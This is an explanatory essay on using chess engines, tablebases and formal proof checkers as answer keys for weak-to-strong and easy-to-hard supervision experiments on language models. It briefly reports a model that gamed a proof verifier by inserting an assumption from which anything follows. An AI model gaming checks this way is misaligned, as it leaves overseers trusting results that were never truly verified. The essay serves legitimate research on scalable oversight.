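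OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company also revised fourteen others, some of them to repair proofs (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

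In total, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2.4 percent, were withdrawn or revised almost at once. The true share with errors is probably higher, because few outsiders had read the manuscripts by then. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field and found seven of interest, only one of which had a Lean proof. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the formalized share as about 42 percent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some errors, possibly serious, and worried most about the proofs that Lean had not checked.

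Without a certificate, a second model's opinion settles little. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and being told it was "a serious hallucination". Either Sol or the model that produced the result may be wrong. A Lean proof would settle the question, provided somebody had read the formal statement and confirmed that it faithfully expressed the result.

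So well under half of the main results could serve as labels, and an expert still needs to read the statement of each one. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI says it will add more formalizations, so the share may grow. The set is also biased, because it contains only problems that the model is reported to have solved. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

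By contrast, on October 26 OpenAI made a later announcement that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem. According to Hindustan Times, it kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Even if the proof is sound, everyone else has to take the result on trust.

### Where certificates run out

Chess shows how quickly the evidence can outgrow anyone's capacity to check it. To prove a forced mate in *n* moves, the attacker needs only one good move at each turn, but the proof must answer every legal reply. The defender replies *n* − 1 times before the mate, so with about 30 legal replies at each turn the proof has

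30^(*n* − 1) lines.

If the defender has 30 legal replies at every turn, verifying a mate in 3 means checking 900 lines, which would take a person 15 minutes at one second per line. A mate in 10 has about 2 × 10^13 lines. Checking them would take the same person more than 600,000 years, but a computer that handled a billion lines a second would need about five and a half hours. Many real mates are much easier to verify, because a king in check often has only two or three legal replies and different lines often reach the same position. With three replies at every turn, a mate in 10 has 19,683 lines.

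Most positions have no forced mate short enough to check. If White's advantage takes 40 moves to convert into mate, the formula gives about 4 × 10^57 lines, and merging repeated positions still leaves too many for a computer. Proving that a position is drawn takes two such trees, one to show that White can avoid losing and one for Black. The trees are even wider in Go, where a player often has more than 200 legal moves. Outside the small endings that tablebases cover, a researcher has only the engine's score.

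Labels of the form "move A is better than move B" also cannot always be proved. If A wins and B only draws, a proof exists in principle, however long. If both moves draw with perfect play, neither is better in a sense that could be proved, and the engine's preference is only a forecast of practical results. A researcher who insists on proofs must therefore discard such comparisons, and with them many of the positions where strong players and engines disagree.

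Even in logic, some correct labels may be impractical to check. Computer scientists do not know whether every unsatisfiable formula has a reasonably short proof, and most expect that some do not. The rule of trusting only checkable labels works best for questions whose answers have evidence of manageable size: satisfiable formulas, many unsatisfiable ones, formal theorems with a known proof, and short forced checkmates in chess.

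### Whether a checkable item is still past human oversight

Critics of the strict rule can argue that it defeats the purpose of the test, which is meant to copy a situation where people can neither produce the right answer nor recognize it. People who have a checker can recognize the right answer, and they could train the model on the checker's decisions instead of weak human labels. The rule would then limit the test to domains where the supervision problem is already solved.

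The reply is that the checker, like the engine in the chess test, is not used to train the student. The student learns only from people's unaided judgments of the formulas or theorems, so the checker could not have improved the labels it learns from.

This answers the objection that the supervision problem disappears, but two difficulties remain. The first is the student's earlier training. Proof checkers can give a language model the kind of training signal that led Cotra to exclude Go. Philipp describes pipelines that pair language models with program verifiers and count a result as a success if the verifier accepts it. In one, a model learned to pass by inserting an assumption from which anything can be proved. If a student has practiced on thousands of machine-checked proofs, its good judgment of theorems may come from that practice, in which case the experiment would be weak evidence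 about what human labels can elicit. Outside researchers often cannot find out how a commercial model was trained, so they would do better with an open model whose developer has published the training data.

The second difficulty is that a strong student model can check some labels itself. When asked about a formula, it can search for a proof or a satisfying assignment before it answers, and find that a supervisor's label was wrong. It has no comparable way to settle whether a long program is safe or a policy is wise. Students may therefore resist their supervisors' mistakes more easily in certified domains than elsewhere, and a good result there could overstate how well students would do in other domains. Researchers could reduce the effect by requiring an immediate answer, though a very capable model may do part of the search internally.

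The supervisors' labels also have to be informative, even when they are sometimes wrong. People can only guess whether a formula with a thousand variables is satisfiable, so a student could learn nothing from their labels. Conjectures are more promising because experts hold real opinions about them and are sometimes wrong. A possible example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claimed limit on the speed of algorithms that researchers had long assumed to be true. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI announced on October 26 that its model had disproved it. If the disproof holds up, a certificate would label the hypothesis "false" where most experts would have labeled it "true", and a student that copied those experts would give the wrong answer. Such a question can no longer be used to test new models once news of the disproof enters their training data.

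## The case that games and formal puzzles are the wrong place to test

Supporters of engine labels and supporters of certificates disagree about which answers to trust, but both assume that researchers can learn something from chess or logic about tasks that have no answer key. Skeptics argue that the properties that make a domain easy to label also make it unlike the work that people will struggle to supervise, so researchers could run the test perfectly and still learn little about that work.

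### Which tasks have superhuman programs

Programs overtook people at chess, Go and shogi under unusually favorable conditions. The rules are complete, so a program can generate legal positions from them alone. Every game ends in an undisputed result, and a program can easily play millions of games against itself or search millions of positions a second. Formal logic offers similar conditions, because a formula determines exactly what counts as a solution. Nobody has built a superhuman program for judging whether a law is wise, partly because there is no quick, undisputed way to check whether a law is wise.

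The domains with oracle labels are therefore not a fair sample of hard tasks. Suppose a training method works in chess, Go, shogi, propositional logic and theorem proving. If researchers had drawn those five at random from all the tasks people will need to supervise, this would be good evidence that the method works on most of them, because a method that worked on only 55 percent would pass all five about one time in 20 (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). But researchers can test only in domains that have an oracle, and these share exact rules and feedback that is easy to get. A method that depends on these conditions could pass all five tests, and a sixth in another game, and still fail almost everywhere else.

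AlphaFold is a partial exception. It had no complete set of rules to train on, but it could still learn from protein structures that laboratories had measured.

The program that first beat the best chess players was a search algorithm with almost no use outside chess, although many people had thought the task would require something like general intelligence. The more flexible programs that later mastered Go also do little else. Skeptics can argue that if mastery of chess showed so little about a machine's other abilities, a result about supervision in chess might show equally little about supervision in general. The comparison is loose, though, because a chess engine has no other abilities, whereas a language model uses one network for chess and conversation, so a habit it picks up in one could affect the other.

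Benchmarks also select which problems to include within each domain. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, a benchmark of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, includes only positions with a single best move. The chess puzzles that Burns and colleagues used also have a known best first move. This makes scoring simple, but it excludes positions where several moves are about equally good or where the choice depends on what the player wants. Medical and legal questions may not have a single best answer.

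### "Best move" and "what the user meant"

The rules of chess determine whether a move wins, draws or loses, even when nobody can work out the answer, but no rules determine what counts as "safe", "honest" or "what the user meant". If someone asks an assistant to shorten a report, they may want fewer words or fewer topics, and they may not have decided which. More computation would not settle the question, because the answer depends on what the person intends.

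Oracle labels also can't measure honesty, which Burns and colleagues define as a model reporting what it believes. They distinguish it from truthfulness, which requires that the report be true. An engine can establish whether a model named the best move, but not whether the model named the move it believed to be best. If the model calls a losing move a winning one, it may have miscalculated or it may know that the move loses, and the engine marks it wrong in both cases. Oracle labels can still test whether training on human labels produces correct answers.

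The difference between the two kinds of concept matters more if models also represent them differently. Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels work best when the concept researchers want is salient to the model, meaning easy to elicit from what it already represents. They cite Wentworth's hypothesis that neural networks tend to form "natural abstractions", which are easier to elicit. "Good move" is plausibly such an abstraction, because it depends only on the rules and a model can hardly play well without representing something close to it. "What the user meant" depends on custom and context, and a model could get high ratings by tracking a nearby concept, such as what the user will approve.

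One way to measure salience is with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. Burns and colleagues trained probes on correct labels for a set of language tasks. The probes averaged 72 percent accuracy, against 82 percent for finetuning the whole model on correct labels. When they first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, accuracy rose to 78 percent. The weak labels made the correct concept easier to read from the network, even though some of them were wrong. Burns and colleagues report these probes only for language tasks, so the results cannot show whether a model represents good moves more directly than good conduct.

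A result on ChatGPT's preference data counts somewhat against the skeptics. Human preferences are closer to "what the user meant" than to "best move", and students at first recovered little of the gap on this data. Burns and colleagues then finetuned the models on the conversations alone, without the preference labels, to make the relevant concepts more salient. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also cheated by using correct labels to stop training at the best moment, PGR reached 30 to 40 percent, which they considered competitive with their chess and language results. This suggests that fuzzy concepts differ from exact ones partly in how salient they are to the model, which researchers may be able to change.

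### Difficulty when everything is on the board

When a chess position is too hard for a person, it is usually because its consequences lie too many moves ahead. ChessBase's *Rocking the boat* describes choosing a move as a compromise between instinct and calculation, in which the player picks candidate moves, follows them through plausible replies and assesses the resulting positions. That assessment is a substitute for a search the player cannot finish. The board contains everything needed to determine the answer, and a stronger player or a faster computer can work out more of it.

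Many open tasks are hard because information is missing. A doctor without a test result cannot deduce it by thinking longer, and a programmer reviewing a change may not know what the customer wants the software to do. Researchers who study supervision already treat missing information and lack of skill as separate problems. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes debates in which the debaters have more information or more skill than the judge. When OpenAI first tested debate, it deliberately gave the debaters more knowledge than the judge instead of more ability. Two debaters who saw a whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, who had to guess what the image showed from those few pixels.

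In chess, the weak supervisor and the strong student see the same board, so the test covers only the gap in skill. A model that has read an entire company's code will also know things its supervisor does not, and a method that works for a gap in skill may not work for a gap in knowledge.

Chess also gives people an unusually easy way to settle disagreements. Given enough time, two advisers who recommend different moves can play the game out from each, as the copies of AlphaZero could in Go. The result is far better evidence than most arguments provide, though it is not proof, because one of them may have blundered. Advisers who disagree about a tax reform cannot see how both versions turn out before the vote. An experiment on debate or advice in chess may therefore succeed because the advisers can demonstrate their claims, which they often could not do in other fields.

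### A student that can predict its supervisors

Burns and colleagues name two main ways in which their experiments differ from the future problem of people supervising superhuman models. One, which they call imitation saliency, is that future models will have learned from so much human writing that predicting the person, mistakes included, may be the easiest way for them to fit human labels. The student models in the experiments had no comparable practice predicting the smaller language models that supervised them, so they may have avoided their supervisors' errors more easily than future models will.

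The students still repeated some of those errors, as their rate of agreement with their supervisors shows. In the earlier chess example, the players choose correctly in 700 of 1,000 positions and the student in 780. If the student agrees with the players in 840 positions, the players can have been right in at most 700 of those, so the student must have repeated at least 140 of their 300 mistakes. Burns and colleagues found the same pattern, with agreement often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. They point out that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Even with limited data, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen the whole training set once.

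Chess comes closer to the future problem when human players supply the labels than when a small model does. A language model trained on records of human games has practiced predicting human moves, so it already knows how to copy human players, which makes the danger of imitation more realistic. Game records also contain an enormous number of human moves, so researchers could keep adding labels and watch whether the student drifts toward imitation.

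The danger may still be smaller in chess than elsewhere. Chess is a small part of a language model's training data, and the model has had far more practice predicting people's opinions than their moves. A student that does not copy its supervisors' chess mistakes might still copy their mistakes about which of two essays is better argued.

Researchers can measure part of this effect. Burns and colleagues propose checking whether results look similar when third-grade children supervise the strongest current models. Chess allows a more controlled test. Human players label one set of positions and a weakened engine labels another, with its strength adjusted so that it makes as many mistakes as the humans. Researchers then train one student model on each set and use a stronger engine to grade both. If the student trained on human labels repeats more of its supervisors' errors than the other student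 does, imitation saliency is a likely cause, although human errors might be easier to learn for some other reason.

### A student that has already read the answers

The other difference is pretraining leakage. A language model has already read human answers to many of the questions researchers use to test it. Burns and colleagues, for example, think it highly likely that their models' pretraining data included questions like those in SciQ, a set of simple science questions. Weak labels may then only need to remind a model of a kind of answer it has seen. Superhuman knowledge could be harder to draw out, because a model may acquire it through practice without reading an example.

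The team conjectures that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning. On seven language tasks, giving the largest models five correctly labeled examples in the prompt often worked about as well as finetuning. Leakage could explain this, but the largest models could also be better at following examples in general.

Chess has the same problem, because the GPT-4 models' pretraining data included games played better than any supervisor rated below 1800 could play. Generating new positions prevents a student model from recalling an answer, but it does not remove the skill the model acquired in pretraining.

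Leakage is in one respect worse in a domain that has an oracle. Strong chess engines have been public for decades, and players post engine analysis of games and openings online, so a language model may have read superhuman chess answers as well as human ones. There is no comparable collection of superhuman judgments about whether a complicated program is safe. A student that surpasses the grandmasters who labeled its training positions may be drawing on engine moves it has read, and in that case the experiment tests the easier kind of elicitation that Burns and colleagues worry about.

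One experiment with images was meant to avoid leakage. The students had learned from pictures without classification labels, using a method called DINO, and were then trained on weak labels from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They did significantly better than AlexNet. Weak labels can therefore draw out an ability that a model has never seen demonstrated, at least when the task is naming what a picture shows, which people do well.

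A self-taught chess network would avoid leakage but would have no practice at predicting people. One solution would be to train a model only on games between weak players, then have it play itself until it surpasses the best people. This model would have learned how people play, and its superhuman skill would come from self-play rather than from text describing it, but it would be expensive to build.

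### What the defenders can answer

Defenders of chess and logic can accept most of these differences and argue that they make the tests easier but still useful. Burns and colleagues expect both imitation saliency and leakage to make their own results too optimistic. If human labels cannot draw out superhuman ability when the target is exact, the information is complete and the model has already read good answers, they are unlikely to do so when all three conditions are missing. Failures would then be informative even if successes were not, and researchers could use games to discard bad methods with little effort.

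This argument assumes that the game is easier in every respect that matters, which is doubtful. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, plain finetuning under the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the performance gap on chess puzzles but more than 20 percent on language tasks. A researcher who had used chess as a filter would have rejected a method that worked better on language. The models may have been less familiar with chess than with English. A failure on chess is therefore strong evidence against a method only if the student has been shown to have the ability that the labels were meant to draw out.

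Researchers can better answer this objection by deliberately varying a game's structure. Epoch AI keeps the identity of its mystery game secret to reduce the risk that developers prepare models specifically for that benchmark, but this prevents outsiders from checking the answers. A newly invented chess variant would have no published analysis to leak, and a self-play program could learn it from the rules alone. Poker adds hidden cards, so researchers can test a student with incomplete information and still use a specialized program to grade it.

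Researchers could also add ambiguity by having human players label moves according to a private goal, such as avoiding risk or keeping their queen, without telling the student what it is. Comparing the student's labels with those of an engine modified to pursue that goal would show whether the student had learned the goal or only the players' imperfect attempts at it. If a method kept working as researchers hid more information and made the goal less clear, they would have more reason to expect it to work outside games. If it stopped working after one particular change, they would know which of the skeptics' objections matters most.

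In these variations, someone still knows the answer. The researcher who assigns a private goal can write it down and program an engine to pursue it. But researchers have no comparable goal to write down when people disagree about what "safe" means or have not yet considered the case.

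## Chess experiments in weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard training

Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong generalization on three tasks in 2023. Chess was the only one where the model had to write out an answer instead of choosing between two. It is also the task closest to what supporters of engine labels have in mind, because a chess engine helped produce the correct answers. But the results were mixed, and people can solve the puzzles that were used.

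### The 2023 experiment

Each puzzle was a position from the website Lichess, together with the sequence of best moves that solves it. The model received the game's moves up to that position, in the notation used in its pretraining data, and had to write the next one. Some solutions are several moves long, but only the first move counted toward the score. The answer to one easy puzzle was a queen capture that gives check, while the answer to a hard one was a queen move that neither captures nor checks.

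The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers finetuned small models on 50,000 puzzles with the correct first moves. These were the weak supervisors.
2. Each weak supervisor chose a move in another 50,000 puzzles. It passed on only its likeliest move, without any probabilities.
3. Larger models, the students, trained on those moves.
4. Copies of the larger models trained on the correct moves, to serve as strong ceilings.
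5. All the models answered 5,000 further puzzles, and the score was the share of correct first moves.

Every chess model trained on its puzzles for five epochs, without early stopping. On the language tasks, students trained for at most two epochs and stopped when they best matched held-out weak labels. The chess students therefore had more opportunity to learn their supervisors' mistakes, which may explain part of the difference between the chess and language results.

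With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and student accuracy barely changed with student size. PGR rose substantially with larger supervisors and exceeded 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, though, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose.

PGR can fall as students get larger even if the larger students solve just as many puzzles. Suppose a supervisor solves 30 percent of the puzzles, and a medium-sized student solves 34 percent with a ceiling of 40 percent. The student's PGR is 4/10, or 0.4. If a much larger student also solves 34 percent but has a ceiling of 70 percent, its PGR is 4/40, or 0.1. PGR drops here only because the larger student's ceiling is higher. Burns and colleagues also thought that the accuracy curves might show inverse scaling, in which a larger model does worse in absolute terms.

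Students with much weaker supervisors sometimes scored below a model of the same size without finetuning. The models had read many chess games in pretraining, so they could already solve some puzzles without finetuning, and larger models solved more. PGR does not show when weak labels have made a model worse. If the supervisor solves 30 percent of the puzzles, the student 40, the model without finetuning 45 and the ceiling 60, PGR is still 0.33, although training on the weak labels lowered the model's score by 5 points.

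Larger chess students also agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller ones did. Lower agreement is weaker evidence of good generalization in chess than on the language tasks. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right, but a chess position usually offers dozens of legal moves, so a student can reject its supervisor's bad move and choose another bad one.

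The researchers also tried to remove bad labels by training the student on only the 5 to 20 percent that the supervisor was most confident about. In both chess and language, this helped when the weak labels were only about 60 percent accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70 to 80 percent.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Bootstrapping is an old proposal in AI alignment. Instead of supervising a vastly superhuman model directly, people would align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align a more capable one, and continue in small steps. Chess was a natural place to try this, because small gaps between supervisor and student had produced high PGRs and large gaps had not. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the weak supervisor and the largest student:

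1. The weak supervisor labeled 50,000 puzzles, and a somewhat larger model trained on its moves.
2. That model labeled 50,000 new puzzles, and a larger one trained on those.
3. The second intermediate model labeled another new set, and the final student trained on it.

The researchers used correct answers only to train the weak supervisor initially and to score the results. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had previously leveled off.

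A made-up example shows how small steps can add up. Let the weak supervisor solve 20 percent of the puzzles, and let the three larger models have ceilings of 30, 40 and 50 percent. Suppose that a single leap to the largest model recovers a tenth of the gap, which brings it to 23 percent. Now suppose that each small step recovers 0.4 of the gap between the current supervisor and the next ceiling:

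- first step: 20 + 0.4 × (30 − 20) = 24
- second step: 24 + 0.4 × (40 − 24) = 30.4
- third step: 30.4 + 0.4 × (50 − 30.4) ≈ 38.2

The final PGR, measured from the original supervisor, is about 0.61. This example is optimistic because each student falls short of its own ceiling and leaves the next one a wider gap to close, so a real chain might recover less at every step.

The chain used three times as many weakly labeled puzzles as the single leap. The extra labels probably do not explain the improvement, since more labels from the same supervisor would mostly have taught the student to copy that supervisor more closely.

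Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on the ChatGPT preference data. Burns and colleagues did not find this surprising, because PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap widened, so small steps had no advantage over large ones. They knew how PGR varied with the gap, on these tasks and on chess, because they had correct labels. People bootstrapping past their own level would not know whether each step was small enough, unless they had an oracle for the task.

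### How Lichess makes and rates a puzzle

Lichess generates its puzzles automatically, using Stockfish's evaluations to find suitable positions in a tiny fraction of the games people have played (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024, *Easy2Hard-Bench*). A typical puzzle begins just after one player has made a mistake, and the solver has to find the reply that punishes it. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, describe puzzles as positions with a single best line of play, with the alternatives usually much worse.

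This selection makes the labels reliable. If one move wins a piece and every other move wins nothing, a modest search can settle the answer. The selection also leaves out many of the positions that are hardest for strong players, where an advantage takes dozens of moves to appear.

The difficulty rating comes from people's attempts to solve the puzzle, each of which counts as a game between the person and the puzzle. If the person finds the solution, their rating goes up and the puzzle's goes down, and a failed attempt has the opposite effect. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 should solve a 1500-rated puzzle half the time and a 2000-rated one about 5 percent of the time. Ding and colleagues use Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo that also records how uncertain each rating is, with the uncertainty shrinking as attempts accumulate.

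Burns and colleagues call the puzzle rating a high-quality but imperfect measure of difficulty. It reflects how hard the whole solution is, while their models had to find only the first move. A puzzle that is easy for people can also be hard for a model, and vice versa.

If nobody ever solved a puzzle, its rating would rise with every attempt and never settle. A puzzle that has settled at 2800 is one that a player rated 2400 should solve about once in eleven tries. People can therefore solve even the hard puzzles in the collection, and many more can follow a solution once they see it. An engine helped make the labels, but strong players could have made them more slowly. The experiment measured whether a large model could surpass a small one on problems that people can solve, so it could not show what happens to weak supervision beyond human ability.

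### Training on easy puzzles, testing on hard ones

In a second chess experiment, Burns and colleagues used the puzzle ratings to test easy-to-hard generalization. They finetuned models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. They tried six upper limits for "easy", from 800 to 1300, and counted puzzles rated above 2000 as hard. Each training set had 50,000 puzzles, except the one for the lowest limit, which had 25,000 because the collection didn't contain enough puzzles that easy.

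Even the models trained on puzzles rated 800 or less beat the untrained models on the test set as a whole. Their advantage often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well outside the training range, but on the hard puzzles they did about as well as the untrained models or slightly worse. Averaging over all difficulties would have made the training look successful despite the lack of improvement on hard puzzles.

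This is a much worse result than Hase and colleagues obtained with school and college questions, where easy data usually recovered 70 to 100 percent of what hard data would have achieved. By their measure, recovery on the hardest chess puzzles was around zero or negative. Finetuning on easy puzzles seems to have shifted the models toward the kind of move that solves them. Such moves may be a poor guide to hard positions, where the obvious capture is often wrong.

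Ding and colleagues varied the difficulty of the training data more finely. Their benchmark covers six domains, and its chess part has 71,763 puzzles for training and 5,000 for testing. They kept only puzzles that take one move to solve and rescaled the difficulty ratings to run from 0 to 1. In their examples, a simple checkmate is rated 0.07, and a puzzle where the best available result is an equal position is rated 0.42.

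The student was a small GPT-2 model pretrained on many chess games, with a special vocabulary for chess moves. The team divided the training puzzles into seven tiers of difficulty and trained a separate copy of the model on each. They trained an eighth copy on an equally large random mixture of puzzles. They then tested all eight copies across the whole range of difficulty and subtracted the mixture copy's score from each of the other scores to see where training on a single tier had helped.

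Copies did best on puzzles about as hard as the ones they had trained on. The benefit spread further to other difficulties in chess than in two sets of mathematics problems, for which the student was the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the mathematics sets, training on the harder problems generalized much worse than training on the mixture. The team presents these gains in a heat map, where their pattern is easier to read than their size.

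The two chess experiments are compatible because they use different baselines. Burns and colleagues compared training on easy puzzles with no training, while Ding and colleagues compared training on one tier with training on a mixture of all tiers. A model trained on easy puzzles could do worse on hard puzzles than one trained on the mixture and still beat an untrained model. The students also differed greatly in size. Ding and colleagues suspect that easy-to-hard generalization gets worse for large models on complicated problems, but their chess and mathematics experiments differ in both model and task, so they cannot tell whether the model or the task was responsible.

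All of these easy-to-hard experiments used correct labels. When tasks extend beyond human ability, a human supervisor would label the easy examples mostly correctly and the hard ones often incorrectly. Neither team tested this combination in chess.

### Language models on chess puzzles since 2024

An easy-to-hard experiment that sorts puzzles by human rating relies on puzzles getting harder for models in the same order as for people. This holds fairly well for strong models. Tang and colleagues tested 17 existing models on 900 puzzles, including 100 at each of four difficulty levels, and measured how often each model got the first move right. The table gives the percentages for five of those models and for C1-4B, a small model the team trained.

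| Model | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 84 | 54 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | 86 | 70 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65 | 59 | 34 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 29 | 15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 11 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| C1-4B | 65 | 39 | 39 | 22 |

GPT-5 solved three times as many beginner puzzles as expert ones. DeepSeek-R1 did no worse on expert puzzles than on beginner ones, perhaps because it was mostly guessing at every level. A difference of a few points means little with only 100 puzzles in each cell. Some earlier models also did not do steadily worse as the puzzles got harder. In 2024 Ding and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus did better on some harder puzzles than on easier ones, and suspected that its training data contained more chess than other models' did. They also put Stockfish's evaluations in the prompt, which may have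 helped the models.

C1-4B's real supervisor was Stockfish, so it is closer to a strong ceiling than to a weak-to-strong student, even though it outperformed Gemini 3 Flash, the model that wrote its training examples. Overall, C1-4B solved 48.1 percent of the puzzles, against 40.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. To produce the examples, Tang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the engine's solution to each puzzle and told it to explain the reasoning as though it were finding the answer itself. They then put C1-4B through a second stage of training that rewarded it whenever its move matched Stockfish's.

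Even with an engine as supervisor, the model gained little from training on hard puzzles. The reward stage added 7.2 points overall when the training puzzles covered many tactical themes evenly, but only 1.1 points when the team chose the hardest ones. Tang and colleagues think that the written explanations of difficult moves may not capture why the moves work.

Another researcher named Tang disputes how much such scores mean. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters to C1-4B's four billion, only on positions and their best moves. On the 20 tactical themes used to test C1-4B, KinGPT found the right first move in 70.3 percent of puzzles, against a reported 53.6 percent for C1-4B. The two scores come from different samples of puzzles, and KinGPT trained on about 13.4 million positions, while C1-4B trained on about 40,000 puzzles in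 each of its two stages.

Tang concludes that models can do well on puzzles largely by matching patterns. Results from a version of KinGPT trained only on positions from Stockfish's games against weaker versions of itself give this some support. It found the right move in 2.2 percent of checkmate positions and produced a legal move in only 28.3 percent. But it was trained on 54,681 positions, about 240 times fewer than the main version, so its poor results may be due to the amount of data as well as the kind.

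Small changes to the prompt may also affect puzzle scores. An earlier model, ChessGPT, reportedly improved from 26.5 to 71.4 percent on checkmate puzzles when the prompt stated how many moves away the mate was. When Tang repeated the comparison on other puzzles, the hint raised accuracy only from 27.9 to 30.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A generalization test needs to use identical prompts for the student, the ceiling and the untrained model, or part of the measured gap may come from wording.

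Help from an engine during the test would distort the result more. Tang used an engine to reject a general model's moves, with reasons, and had the model try again, up to ten times per position. The model's accuracy rose from 1.2 to 21.2 percent, compared with only 2 percent after ten tries without feedback. A weak-to-strong test therefore has to withhold engine feedback until the student has given its final answer, though such feedback may be a good way to build a useful chess program.

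*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., October 2026) introduced a set of 1,118 Lichess puzzles rated 400 to 2800. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model gave every move of the solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55.4 percent of the half used for testing, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 31.7 percent. The team chose its nine models partly for their low cost and ran three of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna, at a low reasoning setting, so these figures do not measure the best systems available.

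Models solved higher-rated puzzles less often, but the reason is unclear because those puzzles are also longer. In this set, puzzles rated below 2000 have one or two moves and those above 2000 have three to five. A model that finds each move with 80 percent probability would solve 80 percent of one-move puzzles and about 33 percent of five-move ones (0.8^5), even if every move were equally hard. Lesort and colleagues therefore treat rating and length as descriptions, not as separate causes of difficulty. Scoring only the first move, as Tang and colleagues did, avoids this problem, although a longer solution may still require the model to look further ahead.

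Lesort and colleagues cannot rule out that these public puzzles were in models' pretraining data, so they also publish scripts for building new sets from recent games. A weak-to-strong test could use the scripts to build puzzles from games played after the student model's pretraining ended.

### What a chess dataset past human level would need

No later weak-to-strong study appears to have replaced puzzles with positions that the best human players get wrong, using an engine to supply the answers. A suitable dataset would contain positions where several strong engines agree that one move is best by a clear margin, but grandmasters with plenty of time choose another. There appears to be no public dataset of this kind large enough to train or test a model.

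Researchers could start by adapting Lichess's method, running engines over records of games between grandmasters and keeping the positions in which a player missed the only good move. Collecting these candidates would take little effort because the human answers are already on record. But grandmasters miss moves when they are tired or short of time, so many of these positions would be within human ability. A panel of grandmasters would need to look at the candidates again without a clock.

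A panel can also fail through bad luck. If each grandmaster has a 30 percent chance of solving a position, all ten members of a panel will fail about 2.8 percent of the time (0.7^10), so about 28 of 1,000 such positions would wrongly appear to be beyond human ability. Researchers could reduce the problem by having a second panel attempt the positions that the first failed to solve, but ten grandmasters spending five minutes on each of 1,000 positions would work more than 800 hours in total.

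Positions that grandmasters got wrong would be suitable for testing but not for training, because a student could learn nothing useful from the grandmasters' labels for them. The training positions should be an ordinary mixture in which the human labels are usually right.

People could still check some of the positions. If the winning idea takes effect within a few moves, a grandmaster who could not find it will often recognize it when an engine plays it out. Researchers who want positions that people can neither solve nor check would have to favor those where the advantage takes much longer to appear, which are also the positions where a wrong engine label is hardest to notice.

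Researchers could use endgames to avoid relying on an engine's judgment, because tablebases can supply the answers. They could choose positions where exactly one move keeps the win and grandmasters do not find it. However, a language model might do badly for reasons unrelated to its supervision, because Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that weaker models already have trouble producing legal moves late in a game.

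## How often superhuman game engines are wrong

An engine with a very high rating can still misjudge some positions, because winning only requires making fewer or smaller mistakes than the opponent.

Engines' games against themselves show that they make mistakes. Under perfect play, every game from the same starting position would have the same result, but Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that Black and White each win some of these games.

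Match results are a poor way to find an engine's mistakes. In *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), a test posted on a chess forum, Stockfish played 50,000 fast games against a copy of itself that had tables of solved endings with up to six pieces. The version without the tables scored 49.82 percent, about one rating point worse, which is within the margin of error. Either Stockfish rarely goes wrong in these endings or its mistakes there rarely change a result, and the match score is consistent with both.

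### How a tablebase gets its answers

Tablebases allow a direct count of mistakes. A program builds one by working backward from finished games:

1. It marks every position where the player to move is in checkmate as lost.
2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move gives the opponent a won position.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it can mark no more positions. The rest are draws.

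A capture leaves fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables first. It also needs tables for other endings with the same number of pieces, because a pawn can promote to a queen, rook, bishop or knight. Lichess' *Op1* gives the example of rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, which requires results from 175 other eight-piece endings.

Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces. There are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions with eight pieces, almost 100 times as many as with seven, and Lichess does not expect full eight-piece tables soon. Its partial table covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, and every capture leads to a seven-piece position whose result is known. These positions make up only 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece positions but are common in practical games, probably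 because a game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and at least one pair often survives.

Some of these answers took people decades to find. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish convincingly that only one move draws in an ending from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Looking up the position in the table gives the same answer immediately.
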